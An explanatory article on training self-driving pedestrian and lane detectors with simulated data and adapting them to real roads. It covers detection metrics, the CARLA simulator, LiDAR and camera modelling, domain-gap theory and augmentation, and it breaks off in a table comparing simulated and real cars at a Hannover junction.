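# Simulation-to-real transfer for self-driving perception: does adapting simulated data make pedestrian and lane detection safe on real roads?

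## What do pedestrian and lane detectors do, and why train them on simulated scenes?

A car that drives itself or assists its driver needs software that turns camera images into a description of the road, including where the people and lanes are. Engineers call this part of the system perception. Most perception software is now a neural network, a program that learns its task from example images. These images can come from cameras on real cars or from a driving simulator, which is a computer model of streets, vehicles, people and weather. Because the simulator stores the position of every object in the scene, it can produce the correct answers, called labels, along with each image. Simulated data consists of these images and their labels.

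Simulation-to-real transfer means training a detector on simulated data and then using it on real roads. Detectors usually lose accuracy on real roads, and researchers try to recover it with techniques called domain adaptation. They can measure how much accuracy they recover, but it is harder to tell whether the resulting detector is safe, because the car brakes and steers based on its output.

### From the camera to the brakes and the steering

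A pedestrian detector takes an image and returns a list of rectangles, called boxes, that should each enclose one person. Each box has a confidence score between 0 and 1. The score ranks the detector's guesses, but boxes scored 0.8 are not necessarily right 80% of the time.

Lane markings fit badly into boxes because a box around a long, thin line may well contain other lines too (He, Guo and colleagues, 2024, *Monocular Lane Detection Based on Deep Learning*). Some lane detectors therefore classify each pixel as line or background, some pick the spot in each image row where a line crosses it, and some fit a curve directly. Whatever the method, the car needs each line separately, as an ordered set of points or an equation, because it steers by the centre line it calculates between the lines. TuSimple, a widely used set of images from US highways, stores each lane line as a series of horizontal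 positions, one for every 10 pixels of image height.

Both kinds of detector learn from labelled images, in which a person or a simulator has marked the correct boxes or lines. For each image, the network makes a prediction, a formula measures how far the prediction is from the label, and an optimisation routine adjusts the network's parameters slightly to reduce the error. Training repeats these steps over many thousands of images. The trained detector fits the kind of image it was trained on and may perform poorly on other kinds.

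*Ergo, SMIRK is Safe* (Borg, Henriksson and colleagues, 2022) describes a complete chain from sensor to brake. SMIRK is an emergency braking system that exists only in a simulator. When its radar picks up an object, software calculates the time to collision. If that is under four seconds, the current camera image goes to a pedestrian detector with about 7.5 million parameters. If the detector reports a person, a second network checks that the image resembles the training data, and a few rules reject impossible detections such as flying pedestrians. The car brakes if the detection passes these checks. *Towards Driving-Oriented Metric for Lane Detection Models* (Sato and Chen, 2022) describes a shorter chain for the usual lane-centring system, which detects the lane, uses a controller to compute a steering angle, and then steers the car.

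The braking system can fail by missing a pedestrian or by braking for no reason, which Borg and colleagues call ghost braking. They rated both failures as potentially fatal. They reasoned that a driver can still brake when the system fails to, but cannot counteract a sudden stop.

### Scoring a pedestrian detector

Intersection over union (IoU) measures how closely a detector's box matches the real pedestrian's box. It is the area the two boxes share divided by the total area they cover. Suppose a pedestrian fills a box 40 pixels wide and 100 tall, and the detector draws a box of the same size 10 pixels too far to the right. The boxes share 3,000 pixels and together cover 5,000, so the IoU is 0.6. With an error of 20 pixels, the areas are 2,000 and 6,000, and the IoU falls to 0.33. In pedestrian tests, a detection commonly counts as a match if its IoU is 0.5 or more.

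An evaluation program then scores the detector's boxes as in *Beyond Overall Accuracy* (2025), a study of how pose and occlusion affect pedestrian detection. It discards boxes below a chosen confidence threshold, then goes through the rest from most to least confident, pairing each with the real pedestrian it overlaps best. A paired box is a true positive. An unpaired box or a second box on the same person is a false positive. A pedestrian left without a box is a false negative, or miss.

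Three ratios follow from the counts. Precision is the share of reported boxes that are right. Recall is the share of real pedestrians that the detector finds, and the miss rate is the share that it fails to find, so the two add up to 1. Here is an invented detector on 100 images that contain 50 pedestrians:

| Confidence threshold | Found | Missed | False alarms | Precision | Recall | Miss rate |
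|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.7 | 30 | 20 | 2 | 0.94 | 0.60 | 0.40 |
| 0.5 | 40 | 10 | 10 | 0.80 | 0.80 | 0.20 |
| 0.2 | 46 | 4 | 46 | 0.50 | 0.92 | 0.08 |

Only the threshold differs between the rows. At a lower threshold the detector finds more people but raises more false alarms, so the engineer has to choose a balance. Many papers report the F1 score, the harmonic mean of precision and recall, which is 0.73, 0.80 and 0.65 in the three rows. F1 is highest in the middle row because it gives a missed person and a false alarm the same weight. A braking system may well need to weight them differently.

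Average precision (AP) summarises this trade-off as a number between 0 and 1, the area under the curve of precision plotted against recall. With the three settings above, precision is 0.94 up to a recall of 0.60, 0.80 for the next 0.20, 0.50 for the next 0.12, and zero for the pedestrians the detector never finds, which gives an area of about 0.78. Real tests use every distinct confidence score instead of three thresholds. The label AP50 means that a match needed an IoU of at least 0.5.

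Researchers also score pedestrian detectors by the log-average miss rate, where lower is better. It is the geometric average of the miss rate at nine detector settings, which range from one false alarm per hundred images to one per image. Researchers count false alarms per image because an ordinary false positive rate would require counting every place where the detector rightly drew no box, and no such count exists.

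SMIRK shows how hard it is to choose a threshold in practice. Borg and colleagues set it at 0.448 to limit false alarms to one per thousand images on their development data. On new simulated images, with people and objects absent from the training data, false alarms within 80 metres ran at about twice that limit. The second network, which rejects unfamiliar images, brought false alarms far below the limit but raised the miss rate within 50 metres from 0.18% to 3.2%. Both figures still met the project's targets, but the simulation had only one pedestrian, no traffic and constant good weather.

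Pedestrians are harder to detect in real images. In *Revisiting the Evaluation of Deep Neural Networks for Pedestrian Detection*, Feifel, Franke and colleagues (2025) trained 44 detectors on CityPersons, a set of real street scenes. For each detector, they looked for the confidence threshold at which it missed the fewest clearly visible pedestrians within about 22 metres, roughly the emergency braking distance at 30 km/h. Seven of the 44 missed someone even at a threshold of 0.01. At its best threshold, every detector also produced at least 0.48 boxes per image with no connection to a pedestrian, or about one false detection every two frames. A car would filter out many of these by comparing successive frames, which the experiment did not attempt.

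### Scoring a lane detector

On TuSimple, a predicted point is correct if it lies within 20 pixels horizontally of the true line. Lane accuracy is the share of true points that the detector gets right. *CARLANE* (Gebele, Stuhr and Haselberger, 2022), a benchmark for moving lane detectors from simulation to reality, widens the tolerance for slanted lines and adds two error rates. The false positive rate is the share of predicted lines that are wrong, counting a line as wrong if fewer than 85% of its points are correct. The false negative rate is the share of real lines that the detector misses. *DiffusionLane* (2025), a paper that presents a lane detector, reports the same three measures on both datasets.

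Accuracy alone can make a lane detector look better than it is. Suppose an image has four lane lines of 40 points each, and the detector traces three perfectly but drifts on the fourth, getting only 32 of its points right. Its accuracy is 152 out of 160, or 95%, but one of the four lines it traced is wrong, so its false positive rate is 25%. If the detector leaves out the fourth line, accuracy drops to 75%, the false negative rate is 25% and the false positive rate is zero.

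### Why simulate at all

Labelling real driving images is slow and expensive. For *SearchAD*, Embacher, Uhrig and colleagues (2026) had annotators search 423,798 images for 90 rare kinds of object and scene. The work took eight months and, at more than a minute per image, over 7,000 hours, and the labels leave out ordinary cars and pedestrians. Three-dimensional labels cost even more because they require skilled workers and special tools, as *From Virtual Environments to Real-World Trials* (2026) notes. Labels produced by software can be inconsistent. Embacher and colleagues found that one automatically labelled dataset had separate classes for "Traffic cone", "Cone" and "Cones". A simulator avoids these problems because it generates images and labels from the same scene description. Borg and colleagues scripted 4,928 scenes with a pedestrian, varying the person's speed, direction and position,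 and did not have to draw any boxes by hand.

Each of the 30 rarest classes in SearchAD appears in fewer than 250 of the 344,966 training and validation images, or less than one in 1,300. The dataset's 90 classes include wheelchairs, rollators and people walking with sticks or crutches, so even a very large collection of real images can have few examples of people who may be slow to get out of the way. Near-collisions are also hard to record, because nobody can ask a child to run in front of a moving car. In a simulator, an engineer can create that scene without hurting anyone and repeat it at different speeds.

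Simulation is convenient, but nothing appears in a simulated scene unless someone puts it there. Borg and colleagues ran into this problem early. Their training images contained almost none of the clutter that a detector could mistake for a person on a real street, and they had to add plain cylinders to the images before their detector could tell pedestrians from simple shapes.

### Source, target and the two baselines

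A detector trains on data from a source domain, here simulated scenes, and must work on data from a target domain, here real scenes. The domain gap is the differences between the two that make the detector do worse. In the most studied form of the problem, unsupervised domain adaptation, the engineer has real images but no labels for them.

To judge an adaptation method one needs two reference points. The simulation-only baseline is the detector trained on simulated data and tested on real images with no adaptation. The real-trained baseline is the same detector trained on labelled real images. Gebele and colleagues give both for TuSimple, using 24,000 simulated training images for the first and 3,268 real ones for the second:

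| | Lane accuracy | False positive rate | False negative rate |
|---|---|---|---|
| Simulation-only | 87.4% | 34.2% | 23.5% |
| Real-trained | 95.0% | 18.1% | 3.8% |

The detector trained on simulated images did worse than the one trained on real images, even though it had seven times as many. The accuracy gap looks modest at about 7.5 points, and an adapted detector with 91.2% accuracy would have closed half of it. But the simulation-trained detector missed six times as many lane lines. Matching the real-trained detector would not show that a detector is good either, since almost one in five of the lines the real-trained detector drew was wrong.

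Pedestrian detectors trained only on simulated data can score far lower. *UnrealEvent* (2026) trained a detector on simulated recordings from an event camera, a sensor that registers changes in brightness instead of whole pictures. Its AP50 for pedestrians was 0.059 on real recordings. Further training on 2,436 labelled real images raised this to 0.356. Event data are unusual, so the figures are weak evidence about ordinary cameras, but they show that a detector trained in simulation can fail almost completely on real data.

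### What "safe" can mean

A claim of safety can mean three things. The weakest is that the detector scores well on a benchmark. A stronger claim is that it works reliably in the conditions where an error would hurt someone. The strongest is that the whole vehicle seldom harms anyone. Evidence for one of these claims is often poor evidence for the next stronger one.

Researchers usually rank pedestrian detectors on a "reasonable" subset of the CityPersons benchmark, which keeps only pedestrians at least 50 pixels tall and at least 65% visible. Feifel and colleagues list ten published detectors with log-average miss rates of about 9 to 11% on that subset. Nine of them also have published miss rates for heavily hidden pedestrians, which range from 33 to 53%. The subset score can make detectors look better than they are, because the selection rule can exclude even a person standing directly in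 front of the car. It can also make them look worse, because distant pedestrians dominate the subset. The detectors that Feifel and colleagues trained did better on clearly visible people close by, with average miss rates of about 4 to 5%.

How badly a detector appears to perform depends on which cases are examined. *Do Not Forget the Obvious* (2026) selected real frames for risk, favouring hidden pedestrians, small ones and crowds, and the detector under test missed 87.3% of the people in them. This stress test does not estimate everyday performance, but an average over easier frames would have hidden the failures. *EPSM* (Gamerdinger, Teufel and colleagues, 2025) gives a starker example from a simulated junction, where the perception model never reports a vehicle approaching from the left on a collision course. The model's F1 score stays between 0.76 and 0.93 throughout because it detects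 nearly everything else.

A car can also hit a pedestrian it has detected. SMIRK recognised the pedestrian and braked in all 25 of its pedestrian test scenarios, but two still ended in a collision. In one, the person started 20 metres ahead and ran towards a car travelling at 16 metres per second, and the car had barely slowed when it hit them. A better detector would not have helped, because this one had responded at the first possible frame. Detection errors can also matter less than they seem to, because a system that processes ten images a second can miss someone in one frame and detect them in the next.

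For lanes, Sato and Chen simulated the steering that would follow from each detector's output, and concluded that some recent gains in accuracy and F1 may have made driving worse. They attribute this to the standard scores, which count a distant point as heavily as a near one, and the edge of a neighbouring lane as heavily as the edge of the car's own. The usual lane datasets also don't record the vehicle's speed or width, as *LSM* (2024) notes in proposing a safety score for lanes, so nobody can tell from them whether a given error would have put the car into oncoming traffic. Showing directly that a vehicle seldom harms anyone requires a driving record long enough to include rare accidents.

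## How do simulators produce labelled driving data?

A driving simulator makes an image much as a video game does, by calculating how its stored scene would look from the camera's position. CARLA, a free simulator that many researchers use, is a convenient example because its developers publish the code. *CARLA* (Dosovitskiy, Ros and colleagues, 2017) describes how the first version was built.

### Building the scene

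Every object begins as an asset, a 3D model with a shape and surface materials. Digital artists made CARLA's first 40 buildings, 16 vehicles and 50 pedestrians from scratch. The developers built two small towns, with 2.9 km and 1.4 km of road. They laid out the roads and pavements, placed houses, plants and traffic signs by hand, and marked where cars and people could appear. CARLA also describes its roads in OpenDRIVE, a standard map format, according to *A Survey on Simulators for Testing Self-Driving Cars* (2021). Software can use this map to look up where each lane runs.

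The simulator then adds moving objects, which developers call actors. CARLA gives each pedestrian a random outfit from a fixed set of clothes and sometimes an umbrella, a suitcase or a guitar case. Pedestrians follow a map that penalises some locations more than others, which keeps most of them on pavements and crossings, though they can cross anywhere. They also try to avoid vehicles, so an engineer who wants a near-collision will usually have to script one.

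Finally, users set the weather and light. The settings cover the position and colour of the sun, the brightness of the sky, fog, cloud, rain and puddles. In 2017 users could choose midday or sunset and one of nine kinds of weather, giving 18 combinations.

### From the scene to a camera image

Most game engines draw the scene by rasterisation. Each object's surface is made of small triangles. The engine works out which pixels each triangle covers, keeps the triangle nearest to the camera at each pixel, and calculates its colour from the material and the lights. Rasterisation is fast, but shadows, reflections and light that bounces between surfaces need separate approximations. Ray tracing follows lines of sight from the camera into the scene and from surface to surface. It handles reflections and shadows more directly but takes more computing power.

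The picture at this stage is cleaner than a real photograph, so the simulator adds a camera model. CARLA's *Sensors reference* lists settings for lens distortion, aperture, shutter speed and light sensitivity. Other effects darken the corners, add grain and a glow around bright lights, and adjust the brightness as automatic exposure would. CARLA (2022) added rain and dust on the lens.

Many of these effects only alter a finished image, but some simulate the camera more closely. Newer code in CARLA derives motion blur from exposure time, which it calculates as the square of the lens's f-number divided by 2 to the power of the scene's exposure value, a measure of brightness. Exposure time doubles each time the exposure value drops by one, so at night street lamps leave streaks as the car moves, as they would in a real recording.

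### Reading off the labels

CARLA fits an invisible 3D box around each object, and its tutorial *Bounding boxes* shows how to turn this box into a rectangular label in the image. The software finds where the box's eight corners are relative to the camera. It then divides each corner's sideways and vertical distances by its distance ahead, and multiplies the results by the focal length in pixels. The focal length is half the image width divided by the tangent of half the viewing angle, which comes to 400 pixels for an image 800 pixels wide with a 90-degree view. A corner 2 metres to the right and 20 metres ahead lands 40 pixels right of the image centre, and a person 1.8 metres tall at that distance is 36 pixels high. The leftmost, rightmost, highest and lowest projected corners set the four sides of the label.

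Labels computed from exact geometry can still be wrong for the image. The rectangle encloses the empty corners of the 3D box as well as the person, so it is slightly too large. The calculation also ignores objects between the camera and the person. A pedestrian behind a van gets a label even if no part of them is visible, and a detector trained on such images learns to report pedestrians where none are visible. To prevent this, engineers compare each rectangle with a second image in which the simulator has marked every pixel by class, and delete the labels of hidden objects. They must decide how much of a person has to be visible to keep the label.

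Another problem is that the tutorial's sample code for saving labels skips vehicles that are more than 50 metres away or whose rectangles cross the edge of the image. If an engineer reused the code for pedestrians, it would fail to label someone stepping into view right beside the car.

The class-marked images also depend on people filing object models correctly. In an older version of CARLA, described in its *Cameras and sensors* documentation, an object was labelled a pedestrian if its model file was in the "Pedestrians" folder. A misfiled model would have had the same wrong label in every image where it appeared. Lane labels can be wrong for a different reason, because the road map and the visible street are separate files. The *Sensors reference* warns that where they disagree, CARLA's lane-crossing sensor can report crossings of lines that aren't visible. Lane labels taken from the map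 would have the same fault.

### LiDAR

Many self-driving cars also carry LiDAR, a sensor that sends out laser pulses and measures distance from the time each takes to return. Simulators usually imitate it by ray casting, in which they trace a straight line from the sensor along each pulse's path and record where it first hits a surface. CARLA's default LiDAR has 32 lasers, turns ten times a second and produces 56,000 points a second. That gives each laser 175 points per turn, about two degrees apart. At 10 metres the points are 36 cm apart, so each laser that sweeps across a pedestrian hits them once or twice.

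Real sensors also lose pulses, so CARLA discards 45% of points at random by default. It gives each remaining point an intensity that falls by about 0.4% per metre. Intensity drops below 0.8 at about 56 metres, and beyond that distance CARLA may discard more points. This extra loss is roughly 6.5% at 100 metres. CARLA adds no measurement noise by default.

In this model, a point's intensity depends on distance and air but not on what the pulse hit, so a window returns as much light as a brick wall. Guillard, Vemprala and colleagues (2022), in *Learning to Simulate Realistic LiDARs*, trained a network on real recordings to predict which points vanish and how bright the others are. In its predictions, points tend to vanish at transparent surfaces and appear bright on reflective ones. Some distance errors arise inside the sensor, and a simulator that outputs perfect distances leaves them out.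 *VisionSIM* (2026) simulates a LiDAR that counts single photons, in which early arrivals can make an object seem closer than it is.

### CARLANE's collection agent

Gebele and colleagues, for example, used these parts to build the lane benchmark CARLANE. They wrote a program that moved through CARLA's road map at random and took one image per metre. They used five existing CARLA maps and left out others, partly because their lanes were mostly straight. Along the way, the program varied the cloud, rain, puddles, wind, fog, the sun's height and direction, and the camera's position. It also placed up to five other vehicles nearby to hide parts of the lane lines. The team collected further images from the same towns with the buildings, walls and plants removed, so that the detector would focus on the lanes.

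A car that always keeps to the middle of its lane would yield images from almost one viewpoint, so the agent drifts from side to side, up to 1.2 metres from the lane centre. Gebele and colleagues used a triangle wave for this movement. It moves the agent sideways at a constant rate and puts 10% of the images in the outermost tenth of the range, compared with about 29% for a sine wave, which slows down near its extremes. At their settings, the agent shifts about 6 cm per image and completes a full swing every 79 metres.

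Most roads are mostly straight, so random driving would produce few images of curves. The team sorted the images into left curves, straight sections and right curves by the angle between the agent and the lane centre, with boundaries at 5 and 12 degrees. They then chose images from each group so that the mix resembled the TuSimple images on which they would test the detectors. This makes the comparison fairer, but it relies on knowing how often real lanes curve, which a team with no labels for its real images would have to estimate.

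The team chose the settings that produced all the variation in the agent's images. Nobody added worn paint, tar seams or temporary markings to the five maps, so the maps still lacked any of these that the original artists had left out.

### Game engines and physics-based simulators

Researchers have worked around this shortage of content since the first large simulated driving datasets appeared in the mid-2010s. SYNTHIA used a purpose-built virtual city. Virtual KITTI recreated drives from KITTI, a dataset recorded on real roads in Germany, including the buildings and trees. Other teams took images from the commercial game Grand Theft Auto V, whose city had far more content than a laboratory could afford to build. But Dosovitskiy and colleagues point out that the game gave researchers little control over events, the environment or the sensors. CARLA provided that control, but its world was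 much smaller.

CARLA's simulated world has grown gradually. Its *release 0.9.13* (2021) added two adults and two children. The December 2024 release, which introduced a new graphics engine, added potholes and speed bumps to one town (MattRoweEAIF, 2024, *CARLA 0.10.0 Release with Unreal Engine 5.5!*). The September 2025 release added a wheelchair, almost eight years after the simulator was first published (MattRoweEAIF, 2025, *CARLA 0.9.16 Release*). Volunteers contributed it, partly to stop detectors from mistaking wheelchair users for cyclists. A wheelchair appears only if the user's script chooses a pedestrian model that supports one and turns the wheelchair on.

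A simulator contains only what people have built into it. A real camera records rain whenever it falls, but a programmer has to add rain to a simulator, and a person on crutches requires an artist and a script. Generating more images doesn't remove this limit, because a detector trained on a million images of the same wheelchair under different skies has still learned from only one wheelchair.

Better graphics can temporarily reduce the variety of scenes a simulator produces. CARLA's December 2024 release had more realistic light and reflections, but it included only one of the older towns and was always set in daylight, so it could not produce a rainy night. CARLA's current documentation lists controllable weather again.

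Physics-based simulators model the sensor in more detail. Ansys' *AVxcelerate Sensors Simulation Overview* describes a camera model that covers the lens, the image sensor, the later processing and the windscreen in front of the camera. Engineers developed the SMIRK braking system and made its training images in ESI Pro-SiVIC, which has configurable cameras, radars and lasers, according to its maker, ESI. Such models can reproduce the faults of a particular camera, which matters if the detector will use that camera. The review *Data-driven Camera and Lidar Simulation Models for Autonomous Driving* (2024) describes them as more faithful than models learned from recordings, but says they need more computing power. A detailed sensor model does not supply missing objects, so the SMIRK team still had to add its cylinders.

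### Scenes rebuilt from real drives

Reconstruction avoids much of the artists' work by starting from a recording. One method, the neural radiance field, trains a network to give the colour and density of any point in the scene, seen from any direction. To draw a pixel, software samples points along the line of sight and blends their colours, giving little weight to points behind something dense. Training adjusts the network until its pictures match the recorded ones. Gaussian splatting replaces the network with a huge number of soft, semi-transparent ellipsoids, each with its own position, size, colour and opacity. A computer can draw these much faster than it can render a neural radiance field.

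NVIDIA's reconstruction tool NuRec now works inside CARLA. According to CARLA's *AI Rendering*, it builds a 3D scene from recorded camera or LiDAR data, and the user can then shift the car's path or rearrange its sensors. The scene reproduces details of the real street, such as a cracked kerb or an overflowing bin, but the recording has no information about surfaces that the car never saw. Waymo (2026), the robotaxi company, reports that scenes made with Gaussian splatting break down visually when the simulated route strays too far from the recorded one. NVIDIA offers another model that fills the gaps with plausible guesses.

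The other road users in a plain replay also keep to their recorded paths. Gasgoo's *Is the World Model the Next Big Test for Level 4* (2026) gives the example of new software that changes lanes a second earlier than the recorded car did. The surrounding traffic does not react, so the test becomes meaningless. This matters less for training a detector on single images, because each image only has to look right.

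A reconstruction reproduces how a scene looks but doesn't identify the objects in it, so it does not supply labels by itself. Lim, Jeon and colleagues (2026), in *Digital Twin-Driven Real2Sim2Real*, solved this by rebuilding drives from ready-made parts. They matched each recording to a detailed 3D model of two South Korean districts and replaced every labelled vehicle with the most similar one from a library. The simulator could then export exact labels for these scenes and for new ones in the same districts. But somebody first had to label the original vehicles and model the districts. The method also recreates only cars, buses and trucks, so any pedestrians in the recordings were lost.

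### Generative world models

A generative world model is a network trained on large amounts of video to generate the next moments of a scene from what came before and what the car does, without a stored 3D scene. Waymo adapted its version from Genie 3, a general model by Google DeepMind, and trained it to output LiDAR data as well as camera images. Engineers control it by steering the simulated car, arranging the road and its users, or describing the scene in words. Waymo's examples include a tornado, an elephant and a pedestrian in a dinosaur costume, which no artist had to model.

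Baidu, which runs the Apollo Go robotaxis, presented a similar system called Apollo World in November 2026. Its simulated cars and pedestrians react to the vehicle being tested, and Baidu already uses it to check new software (Lucia, 2026, *Baidu Tests a New Way to Train Robotaxis*). NVIDIA showed a research preview of its generative simulator, AlpaDreams, earlier that year, according to Rubloff (2026) in *Inside NVIDIA's Alpamayo 1.5, NuRec, and AlpaDreams*.

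These models come closest to producing things that nobody built by hand, although someone still has to think to request them. Their realism is harder to judge. The Decoder's *Waymo taps Google Deepmind's Genie 3 to simulate driving scenarios* notes that Waymo published no benchmark results or independent evaluation with its announcement. Even if a generated elephant looks convincing on video, the LiDAR points on its flank may not be where a real sensor would put them.

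Waymo and Baidu present their models mainly as a way to test driving systems. Training a detector also requires labels, which generated images don't come with. An engineer can supply them by specifying a layout, having the network draw it, and using the layout as the label. Lim and colleagues warn that a box or a class map gives an object's location but little about its appearance, and that networks given such sparse input often turn one kind of object into another. If the layout has a pedestrian at the kerb and the network draws a post, the detector is trained on a post labelled as a pedestrian.

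## Why does a detector trained on simulated images do worse on real ones?

Simulated and real data can differ in appearance, in how the sensor records the scene, in what the scene contains and in the rules for labelling it. Each difference needs its own remedy, so engineers have to work out which one is reducing accuracy. *Training-Free Metrics for Synthetic Object Detection Data* (2026) separates only appearance and composition, which it defines as the layout and the number, size and class of the objects. This leaves out differences in the sensor and the labels, either of which can greatly reduce a detector's accuracy.

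### Four causes of the gap

Appearance covers texture, colour and light. A simulated pedestrian's coat may have no creases, so the detector is not trained on the shadows that creases cast in low sun. Simulated lane paint tends to have crisp edges and lie on even asphalt, while real paint fades, cracks and collects dirt.

A real camera adds noise, blur and glare to an image. A pedestrian who is 36 pixels high at 20 metres is only 12 pixels high at 60 metres, where a little noise can hide the legs. Low sun can overexpose a real image until white lane paint and pale concrete look equally bright, while a simulator with an ideal camera would keep the line visible. *Modeling Camera Effects to Improve Visual Learning from Synthetic Data* (2018) describes adding camera effects like these to simulated images before training a car detector. Judging from examples, the detector then seemed to find more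 small, distant cars in real images, and more cars in overexposed scenes.

Content means which objects, poses and layouts occur, and how often. If simulated pedestrians only walk or stand upright, the detector may miss someone bending down to pick up a bag. A lane detector's simulated training images may never include a temporary yellow line painted beside an old white one.

Differences in labelling conventions cause errors even when the simulated and real images match. *Object Detector Differences when using Synthetic and Real Training Data* (Ljungqvist, Nordander and colleagues, 2023) used images from the game Grand Theft Auto V, whose labels include people sitting inside vehicles and people too far away to see. The team deleted every box smaller than 100 pixels in area, but that would not remove a driver in a nearby car. A simulator that takes its lane labels from the road map continues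 a line underneath a parked van, while a human annotator may stop where the paint disappears. A detector that has learned the simulator's rule will then be marked wrong for points that are correct.

Test scores usually don't separate these causes. *Accurate Localization of Road Traffic Objects on the Road Plane* (2026) reports on a detector trained on 4,748 CARLA images and tested on real images from roadside cameras. Its boxes overlapped the true boxes with an average IoU of 0.538, against 0.799 for the same detector trained on COCO, a large collection of everyday photographs. The paper attributes the lower score to the domain gap, but CARLA's slightly oversized boxes could also reduce the overlap, and COCO is a far larger training set.

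### An upper limit on real-world error

Ben-David, Blitzer and colleagues (2010), in *A theory of learning from different domains*, proved a limit on how badly a classifier can do when it moves to a new domain. Their theorem covers yes-or-no questions, such as whether a patch of an image contains a pedestrian. It applies to every classifier h in a set H, which here contains all the classifiers that a given network could become through training:

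target error of h ≤ source error of h + ½ × divergence + joint error

The source error is the share of simulated patches that the classifier gets wrong. Engineers can measure it directly because the simulator provides the labels.

The divergence measures how distinguishable the two domains are to classifiers of this kind. Any two classifiers from H disagree on some fraction of simulated patches and some fraction of real ones. The divergence is twice the largest difference between those fractions across all pairs. If the pair with the largest difference disagrees on 5% of simulated patches and 25% of real ones, half the divergence is 0.20. These two classifiers look almost interchangeable in simulation, but one of them must be wrong on at least an eighth of the real patches.

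Ben-David and colleagues show that engineers can estimate the divergence without labels by training another classifier to tell simulated images from real ones. The estimate is 2 × (1 − a − b), where a and b are that classifier's error rates on simulated and real images. If the classifier can only guess, both rates are 0.5 and the estimate is 0. If it never errs, the estimate is 2. Half the estimate counts toward the theorem's upper limit on target error, so the limit is then at least 100% and gives no protection.

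The joint error, which Ben-David and colleagues write as λ, is the smallest sum of source error and target error that any one classifier in H can reach. Conflicting labels increase it. Suppose the simulated and real images were identical, but the simulator and the human annotators gave opposite labels to 10% of the patches, such as those showing drivers behind windscreens. Every classifier would be wrong about each of those patches in one domain or the other. The joint error would therefore be at least 0.10, and making the simulated images look more real would not reduce it.

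Measuring the joint error requires labels for real patches, because a classifier's mistakes can't be counted without the correct answers. Unlabelled images can show that real windscreens look different from simulated ones, but not whether the person behind one counts as a pedestrian. The same unlabelled images could occur with a joint error of 3% or 30%. If the source error is 2% and half the divergence is 20%, the target error is at most 25% in the first case and at most 52% in the second.

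The theorem is more useful as a list of what can go wrong than as a guarantee. Its full version adds a term because the divergence is estimated from a limited number of images, and this term grows with the network's flexibility. If we roughly equate flexibility with the number of parameters, which is 7.5 million for SMIRK's pedestrian detector, the term is about 59 even with a million images from each domain. An error rate can't exceed 1, so the bound guarantees nothing in this case. The target error is also an average. If wheelchair users appear in one patch in 1,300, missing all of them adds less than 0.08 percentage points to it.

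### Missing detail in the images

A Fourier transform breaks an image into wave patterns, each with an amplitude, or strength. Broad waves, or low spatial frequencies, carry gradual changes such as the light across a street. Narrow waves, or high spatial frequencies, carry fine detail such as the grit in asphalt. Chattopadhyay, Sarangmath and colleagues (2022), in *PASTA*, measured how much the amplitudes vary within each band of frequencies. In the high band, the amplitudes of images from Grand Theft Auto V varied less than those of images from three real street datasets.

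Chattopadhyay and colleagues think plain textures are the likely cause, and give simulated road surfaces as an example. This could matter for lane detection, because training on smooth asphalt does little to teach a detector to tell the edge of a painted line from a crack or a tar seam. They did not test a lane detector, but their method improved the recognition of road surfaces.

That method, PASTA, adds the missing variation. It multiplies the amplitude of each wave by a random number centred on 1 and leaves the phases unchanged, which keeps shapes in place. The standard deviation of the random number rises from 0.25 for the broadest waves to about 9 for the narrowest. For a car detector trained on 10,000 images from the game and tested on Cityscapes, a set of real street scenes, PASTA raised AP50 from 0.394 to 0.563.

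Much of this gain may come from variety in general, since ordinary random changes such as those to colour and contrast raised the same detector to 0.528. With a larger network, those changes alone did slightly better than PASTA alone. Combining the two raised the larger network from 0.433 to 0.599, but the baseline trained on real images scored 0.704, so more than a third of the gap remained.

### Where the networks differ

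Early layers of a detection network respond to simple patterns such as edges. Later layers combine these patterns into objects, and the last few output the boxes. Ljungqvist and colleagues looked for the layers in which training on simulated data makes a difference. They trained one copy of a 107-layer detector on BDD100K, a set of real driving images, and another on images from the game. They then ran 200 real images through both copies and compared each layer's outputs using centred kernel alignment. This measure is close to 1 when pairs of images that produce similar outputs in one layer also do so in the other, and likewise for pairs that produce different outputs.

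The similarity was above 0.9 in each of the first 13 layers and between 0.05 and 0.2 in the layers that output the boxes. On real images, the copy trained on real images had a mean AP of 0.43 over five classes, and the copy trained on simulated images had 0.12. A third copy, with its early and middle layers frozen after training on ordinary photographs and only its later layers trained on the game, also scored 0.12. Training the later layers on simulated data was therefore enough to produce a loss of this size, although the team did not train a matching copy on real driving images to measure the effect of freezing.

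The early layers were more likely to agree because all the copies began with the same early layers, trained on the same photographs. The experiment also compared only one real dataset with one simulated dataset, and two real datasets can differ just as much. Bhowmick, Özeren and colleagues (2026), in *Generative Texture Diversification of 3D Pedestrians for Robust Autonomous Driving Perception*, trained a pedestrian detector on real images from KITTI. Its AP50 was 0.880 on other KITTI images and 0.111 on BDD100K, where a detector trained on BDD100K reached 0.673. Some of the loss that people attribute to simulation may simply come from moving to different roads and cameras.

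Performance also depends on whether a detector moves from simulated images to real ones or the reverse. Ljungqvist and colleagues' real-trained copy scored 0.44 on images from the game, about the same as on real images, while the simulation-trained copy fell from 0.89 on game images to 0.12 on real ones. The divergence and the joint error in Ben-David and colleagues' theorem are the same in both directions, so they cannot explain this difference. A plausible reason is that real streets include most of the variation found in the game and much more.

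A detector may also learn a shortcut, a cue that gives the right answer in the training data for the wrong reason. If a graphics engine draws people with slightly sharper outlines than the background, the detector can learn to look for sharp outlines. It will then score well in simulation and fail on the road. In a 2026 review, *Domain generalization and synthetic data in object detection*, Hofmeijer, Fokkinga and colleagues at the Dutch and Swedish defence research organisations TNO and FOI suggest that shortcuts could explain why adding a few real images often helps so much. They also list inaccurate sensor models and unrepresentative objects as possible reasons, and leave the question open.

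### Correcting a simulated junction

Two LiDAR projects from November 2026 give more direct evidence, because the teams corrected particular faults in simulated data and measured the results. Both entered the UrbanTwin Sim2Real LiDAR Challenge, in which teams trained detectors only on simulated data and tested them on real recordings from roadside sensors at two junctions, one in Hannover and one in Los Angeles. The organisers supplied a digital twin, or simulated copy, of each junction.

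Chen and Kuo (2026), in *Fixing the Twin, Not the Detector*, won the Hannover contest and attribute most of their gain to correcting the data. They found that the simulated cars were too small and reflected too few laser pulses:

| Cars at the Hannover junction | Simulated | Real |
|---|---|---|
| Length and width | 3.4 × 1.4 m | 4.0 × 1.8 m |
| Height of the top | 1.2 m | 1.5 m |
| Points per car within 10 m | 213 | 406 |
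| Points per car at 30–40 m | 38 | 70 |

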